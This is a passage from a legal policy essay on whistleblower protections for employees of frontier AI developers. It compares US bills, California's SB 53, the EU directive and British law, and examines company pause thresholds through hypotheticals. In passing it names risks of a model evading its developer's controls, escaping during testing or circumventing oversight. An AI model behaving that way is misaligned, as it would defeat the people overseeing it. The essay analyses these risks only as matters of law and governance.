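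This overstates the burden somewhat. The bill protects a report of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is an AI violation. She has to show that a reasonable person could have thought the company's response inadequate, not that it was. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, likewise emphasizes that whistleblowers needn't prove that anyone broke the law, although she describes the requirement as good faith, which is easier to meet than the bill's standard. A cosmetic response shouldn't defeat a reasonable belief that the company has left people in danger, but it would give the company's lawyers another argument.

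There is also a case for keeping the wording, because finding dangers is routine work at an AI developer. A red-teamer may write up a dozen substantial and specific dangers in a month, and her colleagues may fix all of them before release. If every write-up were a protected disclosure, the company could face a plausible retaliation claim whenever it dismissed a red-teamer. The extra words limit protection to cases where a company isn't dealing with a danger, which is when outsiders most need to hear about it. The sponsors seem to have intended this limit, since *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) describes the bill as covering "failures to respond to substantial dangers".

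The wording would also help an employee whose company reaches a pause threshold and continues anyway. If the company's safety framework required a pause, she can cite it as good evidence of what an appropriate response would have been. A company with a vague framework would be harder to challenge.

But the wording could leave the first person to notice a danger unprotected. Suppose the pretraining engineer sees that a model has become good at designing pathogens and tells her manager that afternoon. The company hasn't obviously failed to respond, because it has had no chance to. If the manager fires her the next morning to keep the training run on schedule, the company can argue that she never reported an AI violation. She could reply that it should already have been testing for this ability, but she wouldn't need that argument under the plain danger standard. A careful lawyer might even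 advise her to wait until the company had responded badly, although an earlier warning would be more useful.

That is a better reason than the double burden for deleting the words. Congress has also dealt with routine reports more narrowly in the Whistleblower Protection Act. Under that law, federal employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must also show that the agency acted in reprisal for a disclosure made in the normal course of their duties. A similar rule for red-teamers would address the company's concern without removing protection from the engineer.

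### Amendment 6115

Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy. According to the Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed adding AI whistleblower protections to S. 4784, the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists their amendment as number 6115. Sayidali and colleagues call its protections "nearly identical" to those in S. 1792 and consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. They present its coverage of contractors as an improvement, but S. 1792 covers contractors too.

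The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which means that a senator may call it up later, not that the Senate rejected it. Filing an amendment is easy, and senators submitted more than 200 that day. Most amendments to the defense bill never get their own vote.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte also helped write a much larger proposal that leaves out the danger route. He and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. According to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft is meant to get feedback before formal introduction.

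The draft Great American AI Act drops the second half of the definition of "AI violation" in Obernolte's own 2025 bill, H.R. 3460, although DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists that bill among those the draft incorporates. DLA Piper reports that section 113 limits the term to breaches of federal statutes and rules "related to the development, deployment, or operation of artificial intelligence". Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* gives the same definition. The official summary, Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, also mentions only reports of a violation of federal AI law.

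The draft keeps most of the remedies. According to Fisher Phillips, it covers employees and contractors at any employer, protects reports to agencies and Congress, and includes double back pay and the ban on waivers and forced arbitration.

Section 111 would also create more violations to report. It would require large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it, so ignoring a pause threshold in that framework would violate federal law. Any employee or contractor could report the violation, including the engineers whom SB 53 does not protect when they report dangers. Bullock and Arnold warned that when protection is tied to company policies, a company can avoid violations by writing weak ones. A developer could try this with its framework, but the draft would also require licensed outside auditors to assess whether the framework was adequate. DLA Piper notes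 that the framework and audit requirements would both expire after three years, which would leave employees with fewer violations to report.

Section 113 would protect an employee who saw a danger that the framework didn't mention only if the company had broken some other federal law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that the draft would turn leading state whistleblower laws into nationwide standards, but the draft omits the main protection that SB 53 added for whistleblowers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that section 113 lacks SB 53's notice of rights and anonymous internal channel.

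### What preemption could do to SB 53

For three years, Section 121 of the draft would preempt (bar states from enforcing) any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does with a model before deployment, including deciding whether it meets safety or capability thresholds for release.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks its "sweeping" preemption makes it harmful on balance. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that he overlooks the word "model". Most state AI laws regulate products built on models, such as chatbots and hiring tools, and those laws would generally survive. This is a good reply for state AI law as a whole, but it doesn't apply to SB 53, which regulates model developers.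 The Future of Privacy Forum expects SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 to be among the most affected laws.

It is less clear whether preemption would reach SB 53's whistleblower chapter. A developer can obey a ban on firing whistleblowers without changing how it trains or tests a model, so the chapter looks more like labor law than regulation of development. Trahan's office says the draft preserves generally applicable labor and workplace protections. But SB 53's protections apply only to frontier developers, which the law defines by how much computing they use to train models. The office also lists SB 53, including its whistleblower standards, among the laws the draft would "federalize". A developer that had fired a covered employee would have a serious argument that the employee could no longer sue under section 1107.1.

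If the developer won that argument, California employees would still have section 1102.5, because it applies to every industry, and could use it to report violations of the new federal duties. But they would lose their only state protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, and section 113 wouldn't replace it. Employees in New York and Illinois would lose much less, since their protections for reporting dangers are in general whistleblower laws.

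A court might also limit SB 53's protections to released models, since section 121 preserves state laws on what happens after a model's release. SB 53 would then protect a covered employee's reports about the danger of a released model but not about one still in training, when a pause could prevent the most harm.

S. 1792 has no preemption clause. If Congress passed it alone, a covered employee in California could choose between federal and state protection, and an engineer outside SB 53's definition of "covered employee" would for the first time be protected when reporting a danger.

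In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists the bill's requirements as model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting and ongoing assessments. The list doesn't include protection from retaliation. The sponsors also want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules. If the bill preempted state law without protecting whistleblowers, it would be worse for California employees than the June draft.

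### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed using SB 53's casualty figure to help determine when the government could seek to block a model's release or use. Politico reported in October 2026 that the company had presented lawmakers with a draft bill to that effect. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relays the report, the bill would require a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

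Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then seek a court order against releasing or using the model. None of the reported provisions protects whistleblowers. That could weaken the system, since an evaluator paid by the developer may depend on employees to reveal what the company hasn't shown it.

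A high threshold is easier to defend in a rule for blocking a model than in a whistleblower law, because blocking a model can cost its developer billions of dollars. SB 53 requires danger on the same scale before it protects someone for merely reporting it, although the danger doesn't have to be imminent.

The draft would reportedly preempt some state rules on public disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluations. If it preempted nothing else, SB 53 would still protect employees who report dangers, but the draft could eliminate some of the state violations that they can now report.

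### Where the bills stand

| Proposal | Protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 | Yes, if the employer fails to respond appropriately | Referred to committees, May 2025 |
| Amendment 6115 | Nearly identical to S. 1792 | Filed in the Senate, June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | No | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Not among its reported requirements | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
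| Anthropic's draft | None reported | Presented to lawmakers, reported October 2026 |

PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows S. 1792 still in committee and lists no hearings or other activity for it. congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows no progress on H.R. 3460 since it was referred to the House Committee on Education and Workforce. The larger draft has early backing from House Speaker Mike Johnson, but a House Democratic commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release. Fisher Phillips predicted that the draft was unlikely to advance before the August recess and pointed to the 2027 Congress instead.

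The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The defense bill is the most likely way for AI whistleblower protections to pass before then, because Congress usually finishes it in December. Amendment 6115 can become law this year only if its text is in the version that both chambers pass.

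## European and British laws that allow public disclosure of grave dangers

European Union and British laws sometimes protect an employee who takes a warning to the press, which no American law or bill written for AI employees clearly does. The European and British laws protect her when she reports a fairly small problem to her employer or a regulator, and they also let her tell the public if the problem is grave or urgent enough. Under SB 53, by contrast, a danger has to be grave before she can safely report it to anyone.

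### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to protect, through their own laws, people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, transport, nuclear safety, public health and network security. Breaches include conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of a rule. The protection also covers reports of breaches that are very likely to happen.

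The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. It also covers the outside evaluator whom SB 53 leaves out, because the breach may be at another organization she deals with at work. The developer may not punish her by cancelling its contract with her employer. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume retaliation, and whoever harmed her must prove the action was justified. No contract can waive these rights.

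A whistleblower may report directly to a public authority and needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the report is true. How serious the breach is matters little at this stage. Member states may let an authority close a clearly minor case or deal with serious ones first, but the person who reported the minor breach is still protected.

### When an employee may go public

Article 15 of the directive requires more of whistleblowers who go public. They usually qualify for protection only if they first reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authority has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. Reporting only to their employer isn't enough, even if the employer never responds.

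A whistleblower can skip these steps if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. Under the directive's preamble, irreversible damage includes harm to a person's physical integrity. The directive sets no minimum number of victims, so a threat to one person could be enough. She can also skip these steps if she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because it is colluding with the company.

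In a guide to the directive for AI insiders, Koivula and Koch warn that member states have implemented its rule on public disclosure differently and often treat such disclosure as a last resort. An employee therefore has to check her own country's law before she contacts a journalist.

### The AI Act and the AI Office's channel

The directive's original list of laws didn't include the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which came later. Article 87 of the act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the directive to reports of breaches of the act. This protection began on August 2, 2026, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Some earlier reports may also be protected, because the directive already covered product safety, consumer protection and privacy. AIWI's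 *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that the directive covered the whole AI Act from the start because the act is a product safety law.

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider can submit documents anonymously in any official EU language. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a secure inbox lets them answer the office's questions without revealing who they are. AIWI, which gave some input on the channel's policies, says that three staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties.

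Pingen reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it tells the employee what it has done. These deadlines let an employee tell when the office has failed to act, and such a failure is one of the conditions for going public. The directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same conditions as reports to national authorities, although Koivula and Koch, writing before the channel opened, expected reports to national authorities to get the strongest protection.

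An engineer in California can use the channel too, but EU law wouldn't stop her employer from firing her for it. SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators as permitted recipients of reports, so her main protection would be anonymity.

### Dangers that break no EU rule

The directive doesn't protect an employee who reports that a model is dangerous if its developer has neither broken an EU rule nor defeated the purpose of one. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming reports of other activities that could endanger health or public trust, but this invitation doesn't by itself give the employee a legal right against retaliation.

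The gap is smaller in practice. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, must assess and mitigate that risk, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. A developer probably breaches this duty if it knows its model could help someone make a nerve agent and releases it without adequate safeguards. It can't easily escape the duty by writing itself a weak framework, as it might under SB 53.

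The main doubt is whether risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of a model would qualify, which Koivula and Koch consider unclear. The directive might therefore not protect someone who reports that a model escaped during testing.

Member states may protect more kinds of reports than the directive requires. French law covers reports of threats to the general interest, and Irish law covers reports of danger to the health or safety of any individual. An employee in Dublin, where several American AI companies have offices, may therefore be able to report a danger without identifying an EU rule that the company has broken.

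### British law and "exceptionally serious" failures

Under section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, part of Britain's ordinary employment law, a worker may report a past, present or likely future danger to the health or safety of "any individual". The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show such a danger and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The company need not have broken any law, and one person in danger is enough. The danger can arise abroad, so an employee of Google DeepMind in London could report a danger from a model that a team in California is about to release.

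Section 43B may cover warnings about improbable disasters, because its test is whether people are likely to be endangered rather than likely to be hurt. In *Kraus v Penson*, which concerned a predicted breach of a legal duty, the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. Releasing a model that would create a 1% chance of a pandemic could still meet that standard, because the release would arguably be certain to endanger people. An employee who warned of this may have an easier case in Britain than under the American "substantial and specific danger" standard.

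The conditions become stricter the further a disclosure goes beyond the employer. A worker who tells her employer needs only the beliefs that section 43B requires. If she tells a regulator on the government's list, she must also reasonably believe that the information and any allegation in it are substantially true.

Telling a newspaper usually falls under section 43G. The worker must meet the same standard of belief, act reasonably in all the circumstances, and not act for personal gain. She must also have already reported the problem to her employer or a listed regulator, or reasonably expect her employer to punish her for doing so. If no regulator is listed for the problem, this last requirement can also be met if she reasonably expects her employer to hide or destroy the evidence.

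Section 43H removes this last group of conditions if the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". The worker can then go to the press first, but she must still act reasonably. In judging whether she did, a tribunal must consider whom she told, so giving a document to an experienced reporter is easier to defend than posting it online.

The act doesn't define "exceptionally serious". In *Collins v National Trust*, a warden for the conservation charity gave a local newspaper a confidential report about contamination at a former landfill site on the coast. In 2006 an employment tribunal decided that section 43H protected him because the possible danger to the public, especially to children who played there, was exceptionally serious. The warden didn't have to forecast how many people might fall ill. The decision doesn't bind other tribunals, but if contaminated land can qualify, a credible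 risk that an AI model will help someone kill hundreds of people should too.

Section 43H protects a worker who reasonably believes that her allegation is substantially true, but the failure must actually be exceptionally serious. If a tribunal disagrees with her about how grave the failure is, she can lose this protection even if her view was reasonable. Under the EU directive, she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger.

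### A release next week

Suppose an employee tests whether AI models can help people make weapons. Her results suggest that a new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and she believes an attack could kill hundreds of people. Her managers dismiss the results as noise and plan to release the model in a week.

If she works in an EU country that follows the directive closely, she can tell the AI Office today, because the release would probably breach the duty to mitigate systemic risk. But the office may take seven working days to confirm it has received her report, and the model could be public by then. Her managers' refusal doesn't allow her to go to the press, because she hasn't given an authority time to act. To go to the press now, she would have to rely on there being an imminent or manifest danger.

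The company could reply that an attack would take months to prepare and that it can withdraw the model or add safeguards after release. That reply fails if the company plans to publish the model's weights, because it can't recall them. The reply is also weak if the model stays on the company's servers, because a user who has copied the instructions will still have them after the company withdraws the model. Her case for going public is good, but she would be safer if she also told the AI Office the same day.

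In London she doesn't have to show that a law was broken, and her report to her managers has already met one of the alternative conditions in section 43G. She may not need section 43H, which would matter more if she had gone to a newspaper without telling anyone first. The dispute would probably be over whether it was reasonable to choose a newspaper rather than the Health and Safety Executive, a listed regulator that can receive reports of danger to the public from work activities. The one-week deadline helps her case, as does the executive not being a specialist AI regulator.

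In San Francisco she is probably a covered employee under SB 53, and help with a chemical weapon is on the law's list of catastrophic risks. She can go to the attorney general or a federal authority immediately, without showing that anyone broke the law. But SB 53 doesn't protect her if she calls a newspaper, even if no official has replied by the night before the release.

If the employee expected 40 victims and no other serious injuries, SB 53 wouldn't protect her even for reporting the danger to the attorney general. In London or the EU, the lower figure would make little difference, and it wouldn't matter if she were a pretraining engineer who had seen the results by chance.

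### The case against protecting public disclosure

Public disclosure can expose a company's legitimate secrets to competitors. An employee might reveal how her company trained a model when she only needed to reveal that it was dangerous. The directive allows her to disclose a trade secret if she reasonably believes that this is necessary to reveal the breach, but under its preamble, protection doesn't extend to superfluous information. An employee can usually say what a model can do and which safeguard failed without describing its architecture.

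Disclosures that include details an attacker could use are a harder problem. For example, a warning that includes the prompt that gets past a model's safeguards also shows readers how to do it. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect public disclosure under conditions much like those in Article 15, but they would exclude classified information. That exclusion would not cover most of the dangerous details, because a private company's test results are generally not classified, however dangerous they are. The law could instead withhold protection from someone who publishes details that she should have known would help others cause the harm. The necessity test already partly does this, but it depends on whether the details were needed to reveal the breach, not on the damage they could do.

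The Whistleblower Protection Act can protect federal employees who talk to the press, as it did for one of Chambers's statements. Ganz and Koch overlook this when they call protection for public disclosure unprecedented in the United States. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned in 2003 that his agency planned to take marshals off some long-distance flights despite a warning about hijackings. He complained internally without success and then told a reporter. Hijackers could have learned from the story which flights were unguarded, but it also led the agency to reverse its decision. The agency later fired him. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the agency's own secrecy regulation didn't take away his protection.

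The strongest objection to public disclosure is the risk of false alarms. Suppose 20 employees each go public about a model that has a 5% chance of causing a mass-casualty attack. On average, no attack would follow 19 of those warnings. All 20 may have been reasonable, but the public might stop listening after the first few. An authority can check a warning privately, which avoids frightening people or damaging the company's reputation if it finds nothing wrong.

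The directive requires penalties for people who knowingly publish false information, but these don't solve this problem because the 19 employees were honest. A better solution is for the law to make the official channels work, which can make public disclosure rare. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* argues that insiders who hear nothing after making a report feel powerless, and that this can lead to undesirable public disclosures. Deadlines for a response should reduce such disclosures. They can't help if a company will release a model before the regulator has to answer, so the law still needs an exception for urgent and grave dangers.

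The risk of false alarms is also a good reason to require greater danger for public disclosure than for a report to a regulator. A mistaken public warning can harm a company far more than a mistaken report to an official who keeps it confidential. SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold would therefore be easier to defend as a condition for going to the press, with a lower threshold for telling the attorney general.

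## What the law protects when a developer reaches a pause threshold

If a developer reaches a pause threshold and doesn't pause, an employee's protection in California depends largely on which document contains the threshold. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, so the law protects any employee who reports that it ignored a threshold in that framework, without requiring her to show that anyone could get hurt. If the threshold is in another document, or the company has rewritten the threshold, the law usually protects only covered employees who report a catastrophic risk.

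### How a company's rule becomes a legal duty

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on catastrophic risk. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes the commitments in these frameworks as legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Breaking a commitment violates a state statute, so Labor Code section 1102.5 protects any California employee who reports it to a government agency or a manager.

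This route has no stakes threshold. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy that in 2024 it finished a round of safety tests three days later than the policy allowed. If a developer missed a deadline like that in its SB 53 framework, a receptionist could safely report it. But if the developer had followed its framework, SB 53 would not protect even the head of the safety team for reporting that a model might kill 40 people and injure nobody else.

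The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks but gives them wide latitude over what the frameworks say. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and its review of both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, but nothing on the list requires the developer to pause. A framework that required only a meeting after a dangerous test result would probably be lawful, and an employee could then report the company only for failing to hold the meeting.

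A developer may also change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No regulator has to approve the change, there is no waiting period, and the section sets no standard for the justification. LawAI points out that any employee may report a developer that publishes no justification, but an unconvincing justification still satisfies the rule.

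### What the frameworks say about pausing

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed commitments to halt development as one of the features companies' policies shared. In February 2026, one company removed the best-known of these commitments from its policy.

As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, relies instead on published risk reports and safety goals. An appendix on competitors keeps a narrower commitment to delay, which depends on whether Anthropic is ahead of them. Anthropic argued that some of the old commitments made sense only if other developers adopted them too. In April it added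 that it remains free to pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". This wording allows Anthropic to pause but doesn't require it to, so an employee can't report the company for choosing not to pause under that provision.

Firmer wording in that policy still wouldn't have given employees much protection under SB 53. Anthropic (2026) calls it a "voluntary framework", and the company publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the California law. Anthropic's own rules prohibit punishing staff who report noncompliance with the voluntary policy. In February 2026 it expanded the channels for such reports and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, but it can change all of these rules.

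OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has the firmest pause language of the three companies. Once a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, not only at release, and must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones. But OpenAI designates a different document as its SB 53 framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026. Under this framework, a model whose remaining risk is too high "is not deployed unless" OpenAI adds sufficient safeguards. That is a fairly firm rule about release, but the framework has no rule for halting training.

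Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its stricter document, the Preparedness Framework, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The new version may be stricter still. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. That would amount to a new pause threshold, since a run without the documents couldn't go on. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would codify this requirement.

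Google DeepMind weakened the wording of its pause commitment in 2025. The original Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 committed the company to put deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions, if a model got close to a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready. Under the February 2025 revision, the response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold", which would be very hard to violate because of the word "may". A September 2025 revision extended the company's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, which matters for dangers that arise before release.

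### Whether the law discourages strong policies

In April 2025, Bullock and Arnold warned that protecting only reports of policy violations would "perversely discourage companies from adopting strong internal policies". SB 53 partly avoids this problem because it also protects some reports of danger, whatever the company's policy says. A safety researcher who fears that a model could start a pandemic can rely on that protection. But for an engineer outside the safety team, or anyone who sees a danger to fewer people, protection depends on what the policy commits the company to, because SB 53 makes the policy binding and section 1102.5 protects reports of legal violations. The fine of up to $1 million gives companies a further reason to commit to little, probably a stronger one than the whistleblower protection.

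The companies' conduct since then partly fits the prediction. Both OpenAI and Anthropic keep a voluntary safety policy separate from the document they wrote for the law, and OpenAI (2026) describes its voluntary policy as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The separation could be innocent, since a legal document has to use California's and the EU's definitions, while a company may want to revise its own policy as the science changes. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pause commitment was competition, not liability. So there is no good evidence that SB 53 weakened any developer's safety policy. The law may only have given developers a reason to keep their strongest commitments out of the binding document, but this would affect an employee who wants to report a broken commitment in much the same way as a weaker policy would.

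The ban on misleading statements narrows this gap. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appears. Suppose OpenAI told the public that it halts development at the Critical level, then secretly continued. Any employee would have a decent argument that the statement was misleading. The company could invoke the section's exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. That defense would be much weaker if the company repeated the statement after breaking its commitment.

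Bullock and Arnold propose protecting reports of danger based on how serious and likely the risk is, which would address the problem more directly. They cited a Colorado bill that would have protected AI workers who reported a substantial risk to public safety, even if the developer had complied with every law. If every employee had that protection, a company would gain much less by weakening its framework.

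### Four cases

All four cases concern employees of a large frontier developer in California.

| What happens | What any employee may report | What only a covered employee may report |
|---|---|---|
| The company ignores a threshold in its SB 53 framework | The breach | A catastrophic risk from the model |
| The company amends the threshold a week before release | A missing or misleading justification | The same |
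| The test results are ambiguous | Tests the company skipped or results it misreported | The same, if her belief is reasonable |
| The company uses a dangerous model only in-house | A breach of its rules on internal use, or a missing summary to the state | The same |

#### A threshold that the company ignores

Suppose a framework forbids the company from releasing any model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent until it has safeguards that prevent the model from doing so. A model reaches this threshold, the safeguards fail in testing, and the company releases it anyway. The pretraining engineer who had no protection for reporting a danger is now protected if she reports a violation to the attorney general, the Office of Emergency Services or her manager. A covered employee is protected if he does the same, uses the anonymous channel or reports the danger itself, while the outside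 evaluator still has no protection.

Section 1102.5 protects the engineer if her information discloses a violation, but a week before the release the company can argue that it hasn't violated anything yet. She would be safer if she could point to something that had already gone wrong, such as a problem with a review that the framework required before the decision. A covered employee doesn't have this problem, because she can report a danger before any violation occurs.

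The result changes if the requirement to pause is outside the developer's SB 53 framework. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already paused some work on Astra. If it had continued that work, most employees would have had to rely on the argument about misleading statements, because the instruction to halt development was in the Preparedness Framework but not in the SB 53 framework. The SB 53 framework has a top tier for hacking ability, with a description much like the Critical level, but it doesn't require training to stop there.

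#### A threshold that the company amends first

Suppose the company deletes the nerve agent threshold on March 1 and releases the model on March 8. It has until March 31 to publish the new framework and a justification. For more than three weeks after the release, the public may be able to read only the old framework.

It is unclear which version the company had to follow on March 8. An employee could argue that the company must comply with its published framework, which was still the old version. The company could answer that the 30-day period makes sense only if a change can take effect before publication. The company's reading is probably better, but an employee who had seen only the published version could still have reasonable cause to believe that the release was a violation, and she would keep her protection if her mistake was reasonable. A colleague who knew more because she attended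 the March 1 meeting couldn't make the same argument, so she might have less protection.

From April 1, any employee may report that the justification is missing. If the company publishes a justification that cites new research when the real reason was the release date, an employee may be able to report it as misleading. An employee can also report some breaches of the company's own procedure for making changes. OpenAI's governance framework, for instance, requires it to present material updates to a board committee, so an employee could report a material update that was not presented. But if the company follows its procedure and gives its real reason, even a bad one such as a competitor's launch, only a covered employee still has something to report.

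Before SB 53 became law, Anthropic made a small change with similar timing. On May 14, 2025, it amended a footnote so that its stricter security standard no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor. SB 53 would require a developer to publish a justification for such a change only if it was "material", a term the law doesn't define.

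#### Ambiguous test results

Under developers' frameworks, whether a model has reached a threshold rarely depends on one test score. In OpenAI's governance framework, this is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling it out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

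Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. She runs ten independent tests, each of which comes back positive 30% of the time if the model has the ability and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Two are positive. The probability of exactly two positives is 45 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.233 if the model has the ability, and 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.075 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has the ability is now

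(0.1 × 0.233) / (0.1 × 0.233 + 0.9 × 0.075) ≈ 26%.

Her managers can reasonably conclude that the model probably hasn't reached the threshold. If the framework asks only for their judgment, releasing the model isn't a violation, and her disagreement with them isn't a report of one. If the framework instead treats a model as dangerous until tests rule that out, a 26% chance is too high to rule it out, so releasing the model is a violation that anyone may report. OpenAI's governance framework mentions that the company has treated models this way "out of an abundance of caution", but doesn't commit it to doing so again.

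When test results are ambiguous, a covered employee may do better to report a danger than a fault in the process. A 26% chance that the model has the ability means a lower chance of an attack, because someone would still have to use it, but it could well support a reasonable belief in a material risk. Other employees would have to find a fault in the process. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model, so an employee could report a summary that left out the two positive tests.

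#### A model that never leaves the company

If the company uses the model only in-house, it doesn't have to publish that summary. Its framework must still describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A company that began using a dangerous model the day after sending a summary could go almost three months before sending the next.

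Any employee may report a missing summary or a breach of the framework's rules on internal use, but those rules can be narrow. OpenAI's governance framework applies to internal models only "in some cases", and only for risks from circumventing oversight. Someone who feared that a colleague could use an internal model to build a weapon might find no breach of the framework to report. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. Employees could report a skipped review as a violation if OpenAI put that requirement in its SB 53 framework.

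Protection for reports of catastrophic danger is broader here, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it. If the company has broken no rule, this is the only protection for a report that a model is too dangerous even for internal use.

### Refusing to do the work

Someone who sees a developer pass a pause threshold may want to stop working on the model rather than write to the attorney general. Section 1107.1, in the text on FindLaw, protects only disclosures and doesn't mention refusing to work. A covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk and then refuses to restart the training run is therefore protected only for the report.

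Section 1102.5(c) protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would violate a statute or regulation. That covers an engineer who won't help release a model in breach of the company's SB 53 framework. But refusing is riskier than reporting, because a California appeals court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that the activity must actually be unlawful, so reasonable belief isn't enough. If the tests were ambiguous, a researcher who reasonably but wrongly thought the release broke the framework could safely report it, but the company could fire her for refusing to help.

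Federal law gives some protection to people who refuse dangerous work, but only when the danger is to the workers themselves. A workplace safety regulation that the Supreme Court upheld in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) protects a worker who refuses a task out of a reasonable fear of death or serious injury, if there is no time to get an inspection and the worker has, where possible, asked the employer to fix the problem. Under Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions for work" at their workplace are not on strike. In *Gateway Coal Co. v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Court required objective evidence of the danger. Technicians could perhaps use these rules if a company told them to synthesize a pathogen that a model had designed. An engineer at a desk probably couldn't, because even a pandemic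 that might kill her would put her in no more danger at work than at home.

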